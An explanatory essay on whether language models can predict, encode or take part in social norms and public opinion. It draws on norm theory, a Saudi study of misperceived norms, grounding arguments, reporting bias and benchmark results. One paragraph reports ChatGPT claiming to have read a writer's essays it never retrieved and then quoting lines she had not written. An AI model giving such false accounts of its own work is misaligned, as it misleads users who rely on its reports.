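# Whether language models can represent shared social norms and public consensus

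## Background: what a society thinks, and what a language model is given

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Companies then train it further to answer questions as an assistant, usually a chatbot. People ask these chatbots for help with practical problems, but also ask what is normal, what other people think, and who was in the right. How well a model can answer such social questions depends on what there is to know about a society's norms and opinions, and on how much of that the model is given.

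Suppose one user asks whether it is rude to leave a party early. Another asks what the country thinks of a new policy. A third describes a quarrel and asks whether her sister was unfair.

Answering the party question properly requires watching how guests in that circle behave and listening to what the hosts say after the guests leave. The policy question requires a survey that samples the whole population, uses fixed wording, and counts the people who have no view, and watching people is no help with it. A survey of any size can't settle the quarrel between the sisters, because the quarrel concerns one event that perhaps only the two of them witnessed. The evidence there is what each of them said and did, including the sister's version of the event.

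### Norms, opinion and consensus

The party question combines two questions, one about a descriptive norm and one about an injunctive norm. A descriptive norm is what people in a group usually do in a given situation, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. Most guests may leave before eleven, for example, even though most hosts mind. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), an experiment on language models, separates the two only by how the question is worded. The researchers gave models a dilemma about whether an observer should report someone, and asked "Is it right to report?" for the injunctive norm and "Do people report?" for the descriptive one. They also asked each model what it would do itself, which doesn't measure either norm.

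Public opinion is the distribution of views on a question across a population, including people with no view. A single figure can misdescribe this distribution. For example, a country where everybody mildly favours a policy may have the same average as one split between enthusiasts and opponents. Consensus is agreement by a large majority of a group, whether or not its members know that they agree.

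*The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, gives the most exact account of how norms work. A rule of behaviour R for a type of situation S is a social norm in a population P if a large enough part of P knows that R exists and applies to S, and prefers to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow R, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, and that enough others expect them to follow it, which she calls a normative expectation. Some people prefer to follow R only if they also believe that those who expect them to conform want them to, and may punish or reward them.

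The preference is conditional, which separates norms from habits. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect others to do so, but nobody would take theirs off on learning that their neighbours had. Bicchieri therefore does not count wearing coats as a norm of any kind. She reserves "descriptive norm" for things like fashion, where people want to do what others do but feel no obligation. Psychologists commonly use the term for whatever most people do, and this looser sense is more useful for asking what a model has learned.

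Bicchieri uses a simple game to show why expectations matter so much. Two strangers can each cooperate or defect. A purely self-interested player does best by defecting on a cooperator, second best if both cooperate, third best if both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. Defecting is then the better choice whatever the other does, so two such players both end up with their third choice. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation instead ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting on a cooperator third, and cooperating alone last. Her best move now depends on what she thinks the other will do. Suppose her four outcomes have the illustrative values 3, 2, 1 and 0, and *p* is her estimate of the chance that the other player cooperates. Cooperating gives her 3*p* on average and defecting gives her *p* + 2(1 − *p*), so she cooperates once *p* exceeds one half. Her behaviour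 can therefore change when her estimate of other people changes, even if her values stay the same.

So nobody can identify a norm just by observing behaviour. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972. They repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. An observer would have seen almost no reciprocity among them, yet a norm of reciprocity explains what they did. Prohibitions raise a similar difficulty, because people seldom do the forbidden thing where a prohibition holds, and newcomers mostly learn of the prohibition by accidentally breaking it.

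We cannot infer a norm from people's private convictions either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes a person's own belief about what people ought to do from her belief about what others think people ought to do, and reports that often only the latter affects behaviour. It also describes a rival to Bicchieri's account, by Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors, in which a principle is a norm in a group when a significant proportion of members actually hold the corresponding attitude and a significant proportion know that they do. Mistaken beliefs about others can sustain a norm alone on Bicchieri's account, but not on the rival one.

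Social norms also involve enforcement. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) argues that a model needs to know a rule and also predict who will react to a breach, how, and in which relationship. Leaving a grandmother's birthday early may break the same rule as leaving a colleague's drinks early, but only the first is likely to draw a complaint.

### Convention and common knowledge

Some shared rules involve no temptation to cheat. For example, two friends want to have dinner together at either of two restaurants, and do not care which as long as they meet. The philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 theory of convention on problems like this one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his full definition. A regularity is a convention in a population when everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to, when their preferences about the possible outcomes roughly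 agree, and when each wants everyone to conform provided nearly all the others do. There must also be an alternative regularity that they would have preferred to follow if nearly everyone had followed it, and all of these conditions must be common knowledge. Driving on the right is the standard example.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This requires more than each person knowing the fact. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student knows before class that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Then one of them mentions it aloud. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know, so they can act on the fact together.

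An old puzzle in the same entry shows that the difference has practical consequences. Two diners at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each sees the other's but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy have wiped their faces. Both diners already know that someone is messy, but without the announcement neither could work out that she is messy herself. At the first ring neither moves. At the second, each reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and wiped her face at the first ring, so both wipe their faces.

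Critics have attacked nearly every clause of Lewis's definition, including the demand for common knowledge, which Ken Binmore and Richard Moore both reject. Margaret Gilbert's objection is the most relevant to language models. If hardly anyone in a social circle still sends thank-you notes after dinner, Lewis's definition implies that the circle no longer has a convention of sending them. Gilbert thinks this is plainly wrong, because the convention can outlast the practice. Whoever is right, a century of etiquette books in a model's training data will mention thank-you notes far more often than people in that circle now write them.

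### What Saudi men thought other men thought

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people privately hold a view but believe that most others do not. It makes a society hard to describe, because what people do, what they approve of and what they think others approve of all differ. The best-documented case comes from Saudi Arabia, where by custom husbands made the final decision on whether their wives took a job. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about thirty men from the same area. The average participant knew fifteen of the others in the room.

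The men answered anonymously on their phones, and 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each then guessed how many of the others had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low. The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had seen the figure, 32.0% signed their wives up, compared with 23.5% of those who had not. The increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support, although the study was too small to establish firmly that they responded differently from the other men.

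Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the participants and reached about three quarters of them. The wives of men who had seen the figure were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (16.2% against 5.8%) and to have had an interview (5.8% against 1.1%). Employment outside the home was 9.4% against 7.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The husbands reported all of these outcomes. The participants also had some college education and owned smartphones, so they did not represent the whole country. However, a national online survey of about 1,500 young married men had similar results, with 82% approving and 92% of those who guessed the figure guessing too low. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University, largely reproduced the underestimate but found a markedly different pattern for questions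 about effects on the family. The misperception seems to depend on the question.

Strictly speaking, the hotel result falls short of pluralistic ignorance, because a man who guesses 63% still believes that most of the room agrees with him and only underestimates the size of the majority. The follow-up comes closer, since men who had received no correction guessed that 44% of their neighbours would approve. But on Bicchieri's account, whether the guess falls below half has no special importance, since fear of disapproval from even a third of his neighbours may be enough to stop a husband.

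A model asked whether it is acceptable in Riyadh for a wife to work outside the home would need several of these facts and would need to distinguish between them. In the national survey only 4% of wives worked outside the home, so a model that inferred approval from behaviour would conclude that Saudi men were against it. A model that had only the approval figure could not explain why so few husbands acted on their view, or tell a user what the neighbours might say. It would also need the figure for perceived support. Conversation is a poor guide to perceived support, because in another survey, in 2020, 59% of men said that they and their male friends and relatives discussed the subject rarely or very rarely. Those who discussed it very rarely underestimated support by 40 points on average, and those who discussed it very often by 4. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that the silence could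 result from the misperception as well as cause it.

On one subject, there is fairly good evidence that a model can represent such a second-order belief, a belief about what others believe. Worldwide, 69% of people say they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people think that only 43% would. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, asked four smaller or older models to estimate the perceived figure in each of 125 countries. Given only a country's name, the best two were off by about 8 percentage points. Adding the actual level of support reduced the error to about 5. But an ordinary statistical regression on the same country data did equally well, which suggests that much of the task is adjusting actual support downward. The survey also treated "don't know" as missing data, so the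 figures the models had to estimate don't fully capture public opinion.

Models do worse with less familiar material. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stereotype in qualitatively different ways from people when reasoning about how a social group sees something new and ambiguous. Simulating a crowd doesn't solve this problem. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), researchers assigned groups of model agents a private belief against some norm and let them talk. Average conformity to the norm ranged from 64% to 94% across eight models, so the conversations would have misled anyone trying to infer the group's private beliefs from them.

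### Four channels

What a model can represent depends on what reaches it, and information about a society reaches it in four ways.

Training text is the largest source. It includes advice columns, novels, forum quarrels, etiquette manuals and newspaper reports of polls, and it conveys injunctive norms surprisingly well. Even prohibitions that a visitor would discover only by breaking them get into writing, because people complain when somebody breaks them. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that models trained on such text can judge everyday norms better than an individual person. Text is a weaker guide to how common a behaviour is, since people write about a guest who storms out of a party more than about guests who leave at the usual time. It contains very little of what people keep to themselves, and nothing written after the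 training cutoff. It also under-represents people who write little or are seldom online. In the climate study, every model's errors grew as a country's income and internet use fell.

Post-training is the later training, often on human ratings of answers, that turns a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant. It mostly shifts the model towards answers that raters prefer. This can teach the model tact and what its raters think proper, but not how many people in Peru share their view, because no rating contains that information. The approved answer may therefore displace the accurate one, a worry stated in the title of *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026).

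Many chatbots can also retrieve documents while they answer, by searching the web or a database. Retrieval is the natural way to give them public opinion data, because a document can include a figure's date, sample and question wording. Bursztyn and colleagues tested the effect of giving people such a figure, without using AI. A Saudi survey company was recruiting about 300 women for a day's work as interviewers, either by telephone from home or, for higher pay, face to face in malls. It told a random group of them that 82% of some 1,500 young married men had agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Among the women who weren't told this, 18% chose the job outside the home, and the share was 15 percentage points higher among those who were.

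Retrieval finds only what somebody has measured and published. Before 2017, a search could have found the Arab Barometer, a regional survey in which 77% of Saudi men in 2010–11 were in favour of women working outside the home, but not Bursztyn and colleagues' figures on what Saudi men believed about each other's views. Researchers have tried to fill such gaps with synthetic respondents, which are models that answer a survey as a person with given traits, but these draw on training text and add no new observations of people.

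A model is likely to learn about the user's sister only from the conversation. That is also where it learns which party the user means, in which town and among what sort of friends, and without those details it can't fit an answer about manners to the setting. A user can paste in messages or describe what a third person saw, but usually she gives only her own side of events. The philosopher Lucy Osler, among others, has worried about how far models depend on such one-sided accounts of users' lives. The model's replies are private too. A chatbot that tells one man what his neighbours think does not tell the neighbours that he knows. The men in the Riyadh hotel also got their figure privately, each on his own phone. That was enough to influence some of them, but it did not make the information common knowledge, as the student did by speaking up in class.

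### Representing and checking

These channels serve two tasks that are easy to confuse. Representing what a society thinks means producing an accurate or nearly accurate estimate of it, regardless of where the estimate came from. Checking a claim means comparing it with a source that would have looked different if the claim were false, and that does not derive from the person making the claim or from the estimate being tested.

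Bursztyn and colleagues did a check of this kind on their headline figure, because men might have said they approved of women working to please the researchers. They gave half of the national sample a list of statements that included the one about women, and the other half the same list without it. They asked each man only how many statements he agreed with, so that no individual answer revealed his view. The difference between the two averages put approval at 80%, against 82% when they asked directly. If the men had been trying to please the researchers, the direct figure should have been clearly higher.

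The climate study shows that a model can represent what a society thinks well without checking anything. Its models produced estimates, and Powdthavee and Geiger compared them with the survey. Some of the models had training data that ran past the survey's publication. The researchers removed and swapped information in the prompt and concluded that the models mostly inferred their answers from what the prompt supplied, but could not rule out that some figures came from memory. This hardly matters to a user who wants a decent estimate, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to confirm the survey's result, because a model that repeats a figure from the survey provides no independent evidence for it.

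A chatbot with a good search tool may be able to do both tasks for the policy question. For the party, it can represent the norm and perhaps find a survey of hosts. For the sister, it may know very well what people generally think siblings owe each other, but it can't tell from the user's account alone whether the sister did what the user says she did.

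## The argument that text is not enough

So far, representing a norm has meant estimating it accurately, regardless of where the estimate came from. Many philosophers and linguists would ask for more, and some think a system trained on text can't supply it, however much text it gets. Whether they are right depends on what "representing a norm" means, and people use the phrase for at least three different achievements.

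### Predicting, encoding and taking part

A model predicts a norm if its answers match the way people in some group would judge a case. Researchers test this by collecting judgements of cases that are new to the model and comparing them with its answers. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* compared each participant's error with the model's error on the same scenarios. Prediction in this sense doesn't depend on how the model arrives at its answers, so a large enough table of situations and verdicts could also predict a norm.

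A model encodes a norm if something inside it carries information about the norm and guides what it writes. Behaviour alone can't establish this. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, gives the example of a thermostat, which behaves as if it followed a rule about turning on the furnace below 70 degrees, although the rule isn't written anywhere inside it. Harnad wanted rules spelled out in symbols, which researchers don't expect to find in a neural network, so they apply a weaker standard and examine the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. They train a probe, a small statistical model, to read some property off the activations, then alter the activations to see whether the output changes to match. The probe alone shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

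A model takes part in a norm if it belongs to the practice that sustains the norm, in which people expect things of each other, object when they don't get them, and answer objections. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, contrasts this with conforming to a norm. A captioning program that writes "tiger" under pictures of tigers conforms to a norm of English. A participant can also treat the norm as a reason, which other people may ask for or dispute. If one person says "tiger" and her friend thinks the animal is a leopard, he can point out that leopards have spots and tigers have stripes, and she can ask what makes him an authority. Evidence of participation therefore comes from what happens after a disagreement: whether the system can defend or correct what it said, whether it behaves differently afterwards, and whether anyone can hold it responsible. Schlangen thinks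 a language system fails on the last point because it can't suffer the consequences of being wrong, so the organisation running it has to answer for its commitments.

A person can do one of these things without the others. A small child takes part in table manners long before she can predict what strangers think of them. A historian may be able to predict what would have shocked a Roman senator without ever having had to answer to one.

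### From dictionaries to islands

The sceptical argument has three premises: norms exist in a shared practice of expecting, approving and objecting; text records only part of that practice; and a system that doesn't participate in the practice can't infer the rest from text. If all three are true, a model trained on text can't fully represent a society's norms, and making the model larger won't help. The argument borrows heavily from an older debate about how words get their meaning, and it isn't obvious that all of it applies to norms.

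Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unfamiliar symbols with other unfamiliar symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Learning this way is hard for someone who already speaks another language, and Harnad thinks it is impossible for someone learning a first one. The learner lacks grounding, the connection between words and what they refer to, through perception, action or life among other people.

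As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, Harnad was attacking programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought the grounding problem could be solved. His solution included neural networks, which could learn the features by which people tell a horse from a donkey and so connect the word "horse" to horses. Language models are neural networks too, but a model that learns only from text never encounters horses, so people have extended the argument to language models. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text is ungrounded for the same reason that symbols are. Harnad himself returned to the problem in *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with OpenAI's model GPT-4, where he distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses, from indirect grounding, through words. The distinction matters for norms because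 much of what people know about them is indirect. For example, most people know not to laugh at a state funeral, even though few have been to one.

The best-known version of this argument about language models is the octopus story in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). The paper defines meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. In the story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

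The octopus can probably pass as B in small talk, since those messages have a mainly social purpose and only need to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar-looking messages. A may well accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and begs for help in making a weapon, and the octopus can't give her any useful advice.

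For norms, the most interesting part is the admission that the octopus could manage small talk. An octopus that knows when "great job!" is welcome has learned something about manners from text alone. Judging whether B would take offence at something he and A had never discussed would be a different ability.

Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" They argued that more text would not help, because people keep finding new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. As a prediction about performance, this has turned out to be wrong, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Their claim about meaning may survive, because a system could in principle give good answers without connecting any of its words to the world. In that form, the claim casts doubt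 on whether models encode norms or participate in them, but not on whether they can predict them or give an accurate account of manners.

Bender and Koller's thesis also covers only systems trained purely to predict text, which today means base models. They accept that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from a dataset in which people have marked how one passage relates to another, because such a dataset contains more than linguistic form. Human ratings of a chatbot's answers seem similar. If so, post-training provides a little grounding by Bender and Koller's standard, though only in what raters like to read.

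In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) make the version of this argument that is closest to the one about norms. They rank language learners by what they have access to, in five "world scopes": a small curated body of text, the whole written internet, perception, physical action, and social life. A learner reaches the social scope only if achieving its goals requires cooperating with a human. A toddler who says "You're so lame!" learns the word's effect by watching the other child's face, and Bisk and colleagues think that the most basic part of the word's meaning can be observed only through such effects. They also ask how a system could learn what hurts a particular person, since "Don't be a fool!" may sound playful to most people but cruel to someone who once struggled at school.

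When they wrote this, chatbots mostly didn't learn from their conversations. Companies now train chatbots on users' reactions, but users are usually reacting to the answer itself. If a chatbot tells a user that nobody will mind her leaving early, the feedback rarely shows whether the host stopped inviting her. Osler likewise thinks that one thing chatbots lack is life among other people.

### What goes unwritten

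Text clearly records only part of the practice, and the evidence gives some idea of how large the distortion is. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. Some uses of "was late" must refer to the hour ("it was late"). A second count avoids this problem and shows a wider gap. Knext, a program that extracts general statements about people from other large collections of text, found people being late 31,168 times and being on time 14 times, though Gordon and Van Durme acknowledge that its filters add some distortion. A reader who took such counts at face value would think that people are almost never on time and that murder is several times as common as hugging.

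Writers tell readers things that are new to them and likely to interest them, so they don't report that a man had two legs. Gordon and Van Durme call the resulting mismatch between text and the world "reporting bias". They expect it to vary by genre, so what a model learns about ordinary family life might depend on the proportion of novels to advice columns in its training text. They also think that people never state some knowledge because they acquire it before they can talk.

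But writers' wording often reveals what they take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Wording reveals norms in the same way. "Sorry I'm late" shows that lateness calls for an apology, and "she left before the cake and nobody minded" shows that somebody might have minded. The hundreds of thousands of late arrivals mentioned in web text are therefore quite good evidence that lateness matters to people, even though they are bad evidence of how often people are late.

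This is why text is a better guide to injunctive norms than to descriptive ones. Reporting bias should distort text least where people complain most, which may help explain why models track cultural differences best for vulgar behaviour. Inferring what writers leave unsaid also has limits. Gordon and Van Durme note that even in these more revealing constructions, mentions of planes that crashed outnumber mentions of planes that landed.

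A separate problem is that some people write more than others, which would skew the text even if every writer told the whole truth. Suppose that 20% of a town minds when guests leave early and 80% does not, and that those who mind are five times as likely to post about it. Then for every 100 posts from people who mind there are 80 from people who don't, and the town looks stricter than it is. Pollsters correct for this by giving more weight to the groups who answer least. But most text doesn't come with its author's age, income or town, and weighting can't recover the views of people who wrote nothing.

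The second premise therefore holds, and the gaps are large. Whether they prevent language models from representing shared norms and consensus depends on the third premise, that only a participant could fill the gaps.

### Letters, anthropologists and pattern completion

One reply is that text is itself a social product. People write to persuade, apologise and complain, so a system that learns from their writing also learns from these social practices. *Understanding AI* (2024) develops this reply by arguing that social grounding comes in degrees. On its account, people are socially grounded to the extent that they take part in their community's language games, and children grow into this gradually. It claims that the strongest models already have an elementary social grounding comparable to a young child's, though only in linguistic behaviour.

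Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, defend a more modest claim. They argue that when the chatbot Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary English meaning and is true, because the social conventions and mechanical processing that give human sentences their meaning also apply to Claude's. On their view, meaning is "a low bar" that Claude can clear without a mind or intentions. If they are right, a model's sentence "it is rude to leave before the cake" is about hosts and guests, and is true or false depending on what hosts think. That would answer the worry that a model's remarks about norms are about nothing. But it fully concedes the first premise, since the practice of English speakers fixes what the sentence means, and it gives no reason to expect the sentence to be true.

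Stone and Stojnić's main example shows how little we can infer from meaningful output. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were the strongest, it answered that it would read them as an editor would. It never retrieved the essays, and when she challenged it, it quoted lines she had not written. The exchange has the form that Schlangen asks for, in which one party requests a reason, the other offers one, and the first disputes it. But the chatbot's reasons had no connection to how it had produced its praise. Anyone testing for participation would therefore have to check the reasons a chatbot gives as well as count them.

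Another reply compares the model to an anthropologist who can never visit a town but has every letter its people wrote in fifty years. She could surely learn a great deal about its norms. Harnad's remarks on codebreakers suggest an objection, since he thinks people can decipher ancient languages from texts alone only because they already have a first language and experience of the real world. In the same way, the anthropologist already knows what it is to be a guest and to feel snubbed. The comparison therefore leaves open the possibility that a reader of the letters may need to have lived in some society. But it does refute the stronger claim that she must have lived in this one, because she has never scolded anyone in the town or been scolded there.

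The disagreement is therefore over whether a model has any substitute for a first society. A case that Bender and Koller discuss makes such a substitute more plausible. They argue that a system trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but never shown a program running, could not learn what the programs do. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, short pieces of code that pair an input with the output it should produce. Bender and Koller grant that this is a weak form of interaction data, but say a learner would need its developer to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests.

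Letters often report what people did and how others reacted, such as who left a party early and who sulked afterwards, and these reports are evidence of what counts as good manners. Models seem able to learn from them without any special mechanism, since it would otherwise be hard to explain how well they predict everyday norms. But they can't learn from such reports what people never told each other, such as Saudi men's support for working wives, which the men seldom discussed.

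In the most ambitious reply, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that people themselves behave appropriately by completing patterns, much as a language model does. In their theory, a person acts by asking what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and what a person like her does in a situation like this. A network in her brain predicts the answers one after another, each from what is already in mind, and the last prediction is what she does.

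The theory's example is Alice, who is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The likely completion is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. Remembering that apples are forbidden would steer her away from the apple more strongly, and in many more situations. Alice never assigns values to outcomes and chooses the best. This distinguishes the theory from accounts like Bicchieri's, in which a person with certain preferences works out what others will do and expect.

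The theory defines its terms precisely enough to test. A person who remembers guests bringing wine to dinner is sensitive to that convention if changing the wine to flowers in a fraction *f* of those memories makes her more likely to bring flowers, and increasingly so as *f* grows. She is sensitive to sanctions if adding memories of someone being criticised for bringing wine makes her less likely to bring it. A sanction needn't reach the offender. Telling a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately teaches the friend what people expect of prime ministers, even though it does nothing to the prime minister. A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions, shared among people who are mostly strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative. Researchers could run both tests on a language model by editing the examples in its prompt.

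If Leibo and colleagues are right, a model that predicts what people find appropriate is doing the same kind of thing as people, and the sceptic can't dismiss it as imitation. But they too accept the first premise, since on their definition there are no norms without people who sanction. They also start with adults who already have a culture, and say they have less to tell about how individuals acquire one, which is what the sceptic is asking. And they assume that a language model trained on a large enough cultural corpus is a good stand-in for the network that adults in a culture share, which amounts to assuming that text leaves out nothing essential.

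The distinction Leibo and colleagues draw between explicit and implicit norms makes that assumption look doubtful in places. People can state an explicit norm, such as a law. An implicit norm, such as how far apart to stand in conversation, guides behaviour but is hard to put into words, and people absorb it through repeated experience. A corpus will include complaints that someone stood too close, but few of the uneventful conversations from which people learn the right distance. Leibo and colleagues also note that a model trained only on text from 1950 would absorb very different norms about women and authority from one trained on text from 2025. By the same reasoning, a model trained mostly on the writing of a talkative minority must absorb that minority's norms. They defend the theory mainly by arguing that it explains known facts about norms with fewer assumptions than rational-choice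 theories do. They conjecture, but have not shown, that newcomers to a group will adopt its norms.

### Perspectives in the activations

The Java and anthropologist examples concern what a system could learn, while probing studies examine what it has learned. Bender and Koller already knew of probing studies that had found grammatical structure and similarity of meaning in models' internal states. They regarded similarity as only a weak reflection of meaning, and cited a warning that the choice of probing method can affect the result.

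In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three open models to write as particular members of the US Congress. They trained probes to predict from the models' activations where each politician stands on a standard left–right scale. Although trained only on politicians, the probes also predicted the slant of news outlets when the models wrote in the style of those outlets. When the researchers shifted the activations along the direction they had found with the probes, the models' writing became more liberal or more conservative.

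This meets both requirements for encoding, because the information was present and changing it changed the output. However, the models encode how people at different points on the political scale express themselves, which isn't public opinion because the scale doesn't include how many people are at each point. Politicians and newspapers also write a great deal, so reporting bias and unequal authorship should matter less for them than for almost anyone else.

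The evidence on moral norms is thinner. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases of What Is Right and Wrong to Do* (Schramowski et al., 2022) reports a direction in the internal representations of BERT, an early language model from Google, that ordered actions from things one should do to things one shouldn't, roughly as people rate them. A single direction of this kind can't distinguish what people do from what they approve of. Among the Saudi husbands, what people did, what they approved of and what they thought others approved of all differed. To show convincingly that a model encodes a group's norms, researchers would have to find a separate state for each of these three and be able to change one without changing the rest.

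### Agents that settle on a name

Participation is the hardest of the three to test, and the nearest thing to an experiment on it has no human participants. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model, play a naming game. In each turn, the program drew two agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent could see its own last five turns, including its partners' choices. The experimenters prompted the model to predict a player's next move, without mentioning a group, and treated the prediction as the move. This procedure is very close to how Leibo and colleagues think people act.

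With all four models, the groups settled on a single letter, in three cases by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. With only two letters to choose from, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M over Q 50.8% of the time on their first move, a difference small enough to be chance, but 56.3% of the time by their third. The preference arose from how the agents reacted to their first few successes and failures.

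Ashery and colleagues then planted agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already in use. Comparable experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%.

The agents took part in a convention, in that each adjusted to what others had done and the shared letter existed only because they all kept using it. This convention doesn't meet Lewis's full definition, because agents that don't know they belong to a group can't have common knowledge of what the group does. It is even further from being a norm. Bicchieri's account and that of Leibo and colleagues both hold that criticism and expectations that others can violate make a norm, and although the game deducted points, no agent criticised another or had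 such expectations of it.

The results also don't show that models can predict or encode human norms. Ashery and colleagues say they don't treat their agents as stand-ins for people, and the wide range of thresholds suggests they were right not to. A test of participation in norms would have to let agents object to each other's choices, then check whether agents that only overheard the objection changed their behaviour and began to object too.

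## How well models estimate everyday norms

Prediction is much easier to test than encoding or participation. Models predict everyday norms in the United States very well, but they are bad at predicting how norms differ between societies.

### 555 American scenarios

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues paired 37 behaviours, such as laughing, reading and belching, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of these pairs from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each of the 555 pairs received about 40 ratings. The researchers later asked models to estimate the average American rating of every pair to two decimal places.

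The researchers scored each model by the average distance between its estimates and the true average ratings, and scored each participant the same way using her own ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points, closer than any of the 555 participants. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, tested a few months later, were off by 0.76 to 0.87 points and beat between 98.0% and 99.5% of participants. Participants were at a disadvantage because they could only give whole numbers. But after the researchers rounded the models' estimates too, GPT-4.5 still beat 553 participants, and the other models beat 96.0% to 98.7%.

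A more serious objection is that the models and the people had different tasks. The participants rated how appropriate they themselves found each behaviour, and were not asked to guess the average rating. Someone who doesn't mind dancing in a lift, but knows that most people object to it, gets a lower score for answering honestly. Strimling and colleagues reply that appropriateness ratings mostly reflect a shared standard and only partly personal taste. That seems right for belching in church, but less so for behaviour that people know they disagree about.

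The same four researchers dealt with this objection in a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), which compared six models with 320 people who also estimated the population's averages. The models clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if each behaviour were simply right or wrong, but a population's average is rarely extreme because some people usually disagree.

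A good model predicts what Americans find appropriate better than a randomly chosen American does, but it can still make odd mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated the appropriateness of reading in church at 2.73, whereas people rated it at 6.43, probably because they were thinking of hymns and prayers. All four models in the 2025 study rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, perhaps because films and novels often depict it. All four also rated mumbling at the movies as less acceptable than people did, even though it disturbs others less than talking at normal volume.

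### Shared errors

The main result of the follow-up was that averaging estimates improved accuracy greatly for people but only slightly for models. This was because different models made similar errors, as did repeated runs of the same model, while individual people made much larger errors that varied from person to person. A mixture of models and people did better than either alone.

Some simple arithmetic explains this. Suppose that *n* estimators each make errors with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of *s*, that the errors average out to zero over many scenarios, and that any two estimators' errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the error in their average is then

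*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

If *n* estimators each have variance *s*² and any two have correlation *r*, the variance of their average is the sum of the covariances over all *n*² ordered pairs, divided by *n*². Each of the *n* estimators paired with itself contributes *s*², and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) pairs of different estimators contributes *rs*². The variance is therefore *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]. Adding estimators shrinks (1 − *r*)/*n* towards zero, but the variance never falls below *rs*².

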